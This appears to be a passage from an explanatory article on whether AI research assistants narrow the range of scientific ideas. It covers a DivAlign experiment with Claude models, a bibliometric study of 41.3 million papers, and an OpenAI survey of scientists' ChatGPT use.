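One possible remedy is to give the assistant information about each researcher, so that people with different backgrounds receive different ideas. Xu and colleagues tested this in a simulation. In a pilot, they gave a Claude Haiku model short biographies and publication titles for 24 researchers in three areas of AI and asked it to suggest one research direction for each. Twenty of the 24 received a direction unlike anyone else's. The other four formed two pairs with near-identical directions, all on measuring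 uncertainty in clinical image analysis.

The main test used the public profiles of 95 researchers in five areas of AI, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at every stage. The system, called DivAlign, first writes a detailed profile of each researcher from up to 15 papers. It then proposes five research directions per person and scores each from 0 to 1 for how well it fits that person. The score averages three ratings: whether the researcher could carry out the work, whether they know the literature well enough to defend it, and whether it would extend their skills.

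Finally, the system chooses one direction per person, using a rule that penalises overlap:

selection score = fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest direction already chosen

Suppose one of a researcher's candidates has a fit of 0.80 but a cosine similarity of 0.7 to a direction someone else has received. It scores 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66. A second candidate, with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.4, scores 0.78 − 0.08 = 0.70, so the system chooses it. Its fit is slightly lower, but choosing it helps the group avoid a near-duplicate.

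| How the system chose each person's direction | Average similarity to the closest other direction | Average fit |
|---|---|---|
| Short profile, one candidate | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Detailed profile, one candidate | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Detailed profile, best-fitting of five candidates | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Detailed profile, five candidates, penalty for overlap | 0.608 | 0.773 |

Personalising the directions with detailed profiles improved their fit but left their overlap unchanged, perhaps because researchers in the same area have similar profiles. Overlap fell when the model wrote five candidates per person, and fell further when the system compared candidates across the whole group. The normalised Vendi score of the pool rose from 0.220 with short profiles to 0.289 with the full system.

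A more capable model didn't solve the problem either. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidates and the system chose the best-fitting one for each person, the average similarity to the closest other direction was 0.689, compared with 0.663 for Haiku. With the penalty for overlap, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.620 for Sonnet and 0.608 for Haiku.

Overlap also increased as the researchers enlarged the group from 20 people to 95. Some of that increase is unavoidable and would also occur with human ideas, because the closest match to any idea tends to be more similar when there are more ideas to compare it with.

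In a blind test, sixteen AI researchers compared sets of five directions and preferred DivAlign's sets more often than those from short profiles for breadth, distinctness and quality. A language model, not the researchers, rated how well each direction suited the person who would receive it, so the finding that the penalty barely reduced fit depends on the model's judgement.

The study shows how a developer could increase the variety of suggestions across a group, but the 95 researchers never used the system. They might have ignored its suggestions or already had more varied plans. Comparing the suggestions with what the same researchers published after 2022, when their profiles end, could provide a human baseline, although the model may have seen those papers in training.

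The penalty also works only if one program has access to everyone's suggestions. Five laboratories using separate accounts or rival assistants would have no such program, and some would not want to share their unpublished plans with one.

### Four decades of research papers

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published the study in January 2026, and the news agency PTI summarised its main result as a benefit to individual careers alongside a narrower range of topics.

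Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers, and there was 22% less engagement among the papers that cited them. These figures depend on how the researchers defined AI use, topic range and engagement.

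#### What counted as using AI

To identify AI use, Hao and colleagues trained the language model BERT on papers from journals and conferences devoted to AI. They then ran it on the title and abstract of every paper in the six fields, and it classified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. Human experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers. Against their labels, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the classifier found. It wrongly flagged, for example, a geoscience paper that used "deep" to describe uncertainty, not a neural network.

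The classifier can detect AI only when the title or abstract reveals it. If a biologist asks ChatGPT for a hypothesis and tests it with ordinary laboratory work, the abstract probably won't mention ChatGPT, and the classifier will count the paper as not using AI. It could also count a paper as AI research because it used principal component analysis, a statistical technique much older than chatbots.

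The study therefore mostly concerns earlier methods. The most common include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are widely used to analyse images. These tools help scientists analyse data but don't propose hypotheses in conversation. Language models appear only in the last period, from 2023, and Hao and colleagues describe their results for that period as preliminary. *The Thrill of Surprise*, the University of Chicago's summary page for the project, makes the stronger claim that the pattern "persists and increases" up to today's language models, but the paper's more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

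Bao and colleagues' analysis of 39 million papers comes closer to the effect of today's assistants, though it doesn't establish the cause either.

#### How the study measured the range of topics

Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from a field, and for each sample they calculated:

topic range = the largest value of |pᵢ − c|

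Here pᵢ is the embedding of paper i, c is the average of the sample's embeddings, and |pᵢ − c| is the straight-line distance between them. The range is the distance from the centre of the sample to the paper farthest from it. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times per field and compared the medians. Equal sample sizes matter because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme paper.

The three ward hypotheses from earlier, with embeddings (5, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 5), illustrate the calculation. Their average is (3, 2.7). The hypothesis about drinking water is furthest from it, so its distance of 3.8 is the topic range. Without that hypothesis, the average moves to (4.5, 1.5) and the range falls to 1.6. One unusual item can therefore determine the range, and in a sample of 1,000 papers the other 999 could bunch together without changing it much.

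Two other results make it less likely that the narrowing comes only from outliers. The distribution of AI papers across topics had lower entropy in all six fields, meaning the papers were more concentrated. AI papers also covered a smaller range of topics in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It doesn't track the range of a whole field over time, so it isn't the share of topics that science has lost. Adding a narrow group of AI papers to a broad literature leaves the other topics in place, just as the assistant's two suggestions left the five researchers' own ideas in place. A field loses topics only if scientists give up other work to do AI research. That may well happen, but this comparison doesn't measure how often.

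The comparison group also matters. Papers that share any technique are likely to cover less ground than the rest of their field, because a technique suits some problems better than others. A useful baseline would be papers that use a different technique, such as electron microscopy. If those papers were also about 5% narrower, the narrowing would reflect specialisation in general rather than an effect particular to AI.

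Hao and colleagues attribute the concentration mainly to the availability of data. AI research clustered in areas with abundant data, while funding priorities and the impact of earlier work were almost unrelated to where scientists used AI. This explanation is plausible for the older methods, which need many examples to learn from. It applies less clearly to a chat assistant, which can propose a hypothesis about a subject with hardly any data. An assistant could still favour popular subjects because they make up more of the text it learned from.

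#### What lower engagement means

The 22% figure concerns citations and doesn't measure how often scientists talk or work together. The researchers took all the later papers that cite one original paper and counted how many pairs of them also cite each other:

engagement = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of later papers and k is the number of citations among them. If five papers cite the same study, they form ten pairs. If citations link two of those pairs, engagement is 20%.

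Hao and colleagues interpret the lower figure for AI papers as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many people work on one popular topic without building on each other's results. They also examined about 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same work. Pairs without a citation between them were typically further apart in subject than pairs with one, but the closest pairs without a citation were much closer than the closest pairs with one. They take this as evidence that some scientists unknowingly duplicate each other's work. But there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, so the closest of those would tend to be closer by chance.

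Low engagement could also have a more favourable explanation, which is that AI methods spread widely. The papers that cite an AI study cover 3.46% more ground on average than the papers that cite other studies. If a new method for analysing images is useful to both cancer researchers and geologists, both will cite it but have little reason to cite each other. Comparing only later papers on the same subject could help show which explanation is right.

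The pattern also differs from Zollman's models, where a community can settle on an answer too early because everyone sees everyone else's results. Hao and colleagues found that narrower topics go together with fewer links between papers, so any loss of variety would more likely come from shared data and incentives than from too much communication.

#### Whether AI caused the career benefits

For their career figures, the researchers classed scientists as AI users if they had published at least one AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. Suppose AI had no effect on productivity and each paper had the same 0.75% chance of using it. A scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. AI users would then appear more productive than other scientists.

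The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that AI simply attracted people who were already successful. But these scientists could still differ later in funding, ambition or laboratory size, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Team composition might also affect the range of hypotheses. AI papers averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 for other papers, while the gap for established scientists was smaller (3.58 compared with 4.01). If AI tools replace work that junior colleagues used to do, each project loses people who might have suggested different hypotheses. The study counted authors and not ideas, so it can't show whether this happens.

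Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can also help scientists replicate results and develop practical solutions. According to PTI, they recommend rewarding research in areas with little data and building AI systems for exploration as well as optimisation.

### What scientists ask ChatGPT to do

OpenAI's November 2026 study of 1,819 academic scientists, by Liao and colleagues, concerns today's assistants. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate when they were exploring research directions. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

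OpenAI had a commercial interest in the results. Two of the three researchers work at the company, and one of them also works at Duke University. The third, Chris Liao, is at the University of California, Berkeley, and is a paid contractor for OpenAI. The study has not been peer reviewed.

The scientists followed up after about a third of their requests on average, asking the model for clarification, a check or a revision, and did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. But the follow-up rate does not distinguish requests that refine the same hypothesis, such as "make this more specific", from requests for new ones, such as "what else could explain this?" Scientists who did not follow up may also have rejected the answer or checked it elsewhere.

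In a survey of 251 participants, scientists estimated that generating ideas would take twice as long without AI, according to 许. About 45% also said they had to spend time checking or correcting the output. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the claimed gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are poor judges of their own productivity. Even if the estimate is right, AI can speed up work on ideas without widening their range, as it might have for the five researchers who adopted the same four hypotheses.

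The study has no comparison group and no record of what the scientists would have investigated without ChatGPT. It also doesn't measure how similar the model's proposals to different scientists were. This measurement will matter more as the programme grows. According to 智东西, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had already joined, so many people in one field could be asking the same company's models what to study next. UA.News reports that the researchers themselves note a concern that this could concentrate work on popular topics.

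OpenAI is well placed to measure the overlap. With the scientists' consent, software like the program that sorted the messages could extract each research question that ChatGPT proposed, group the questions by field and calculate their pooled diversity without anyone reading the conversations. Questions that scientists in the same field wrote themselves would provide a baseline. Learning whether the tool changed what scientists went on to study would still require random assignment. When more scientists apply than the programme can admit, OpenAI could choose among them by lottery and compare the later papers of those admitted with those of the scientists turned away.
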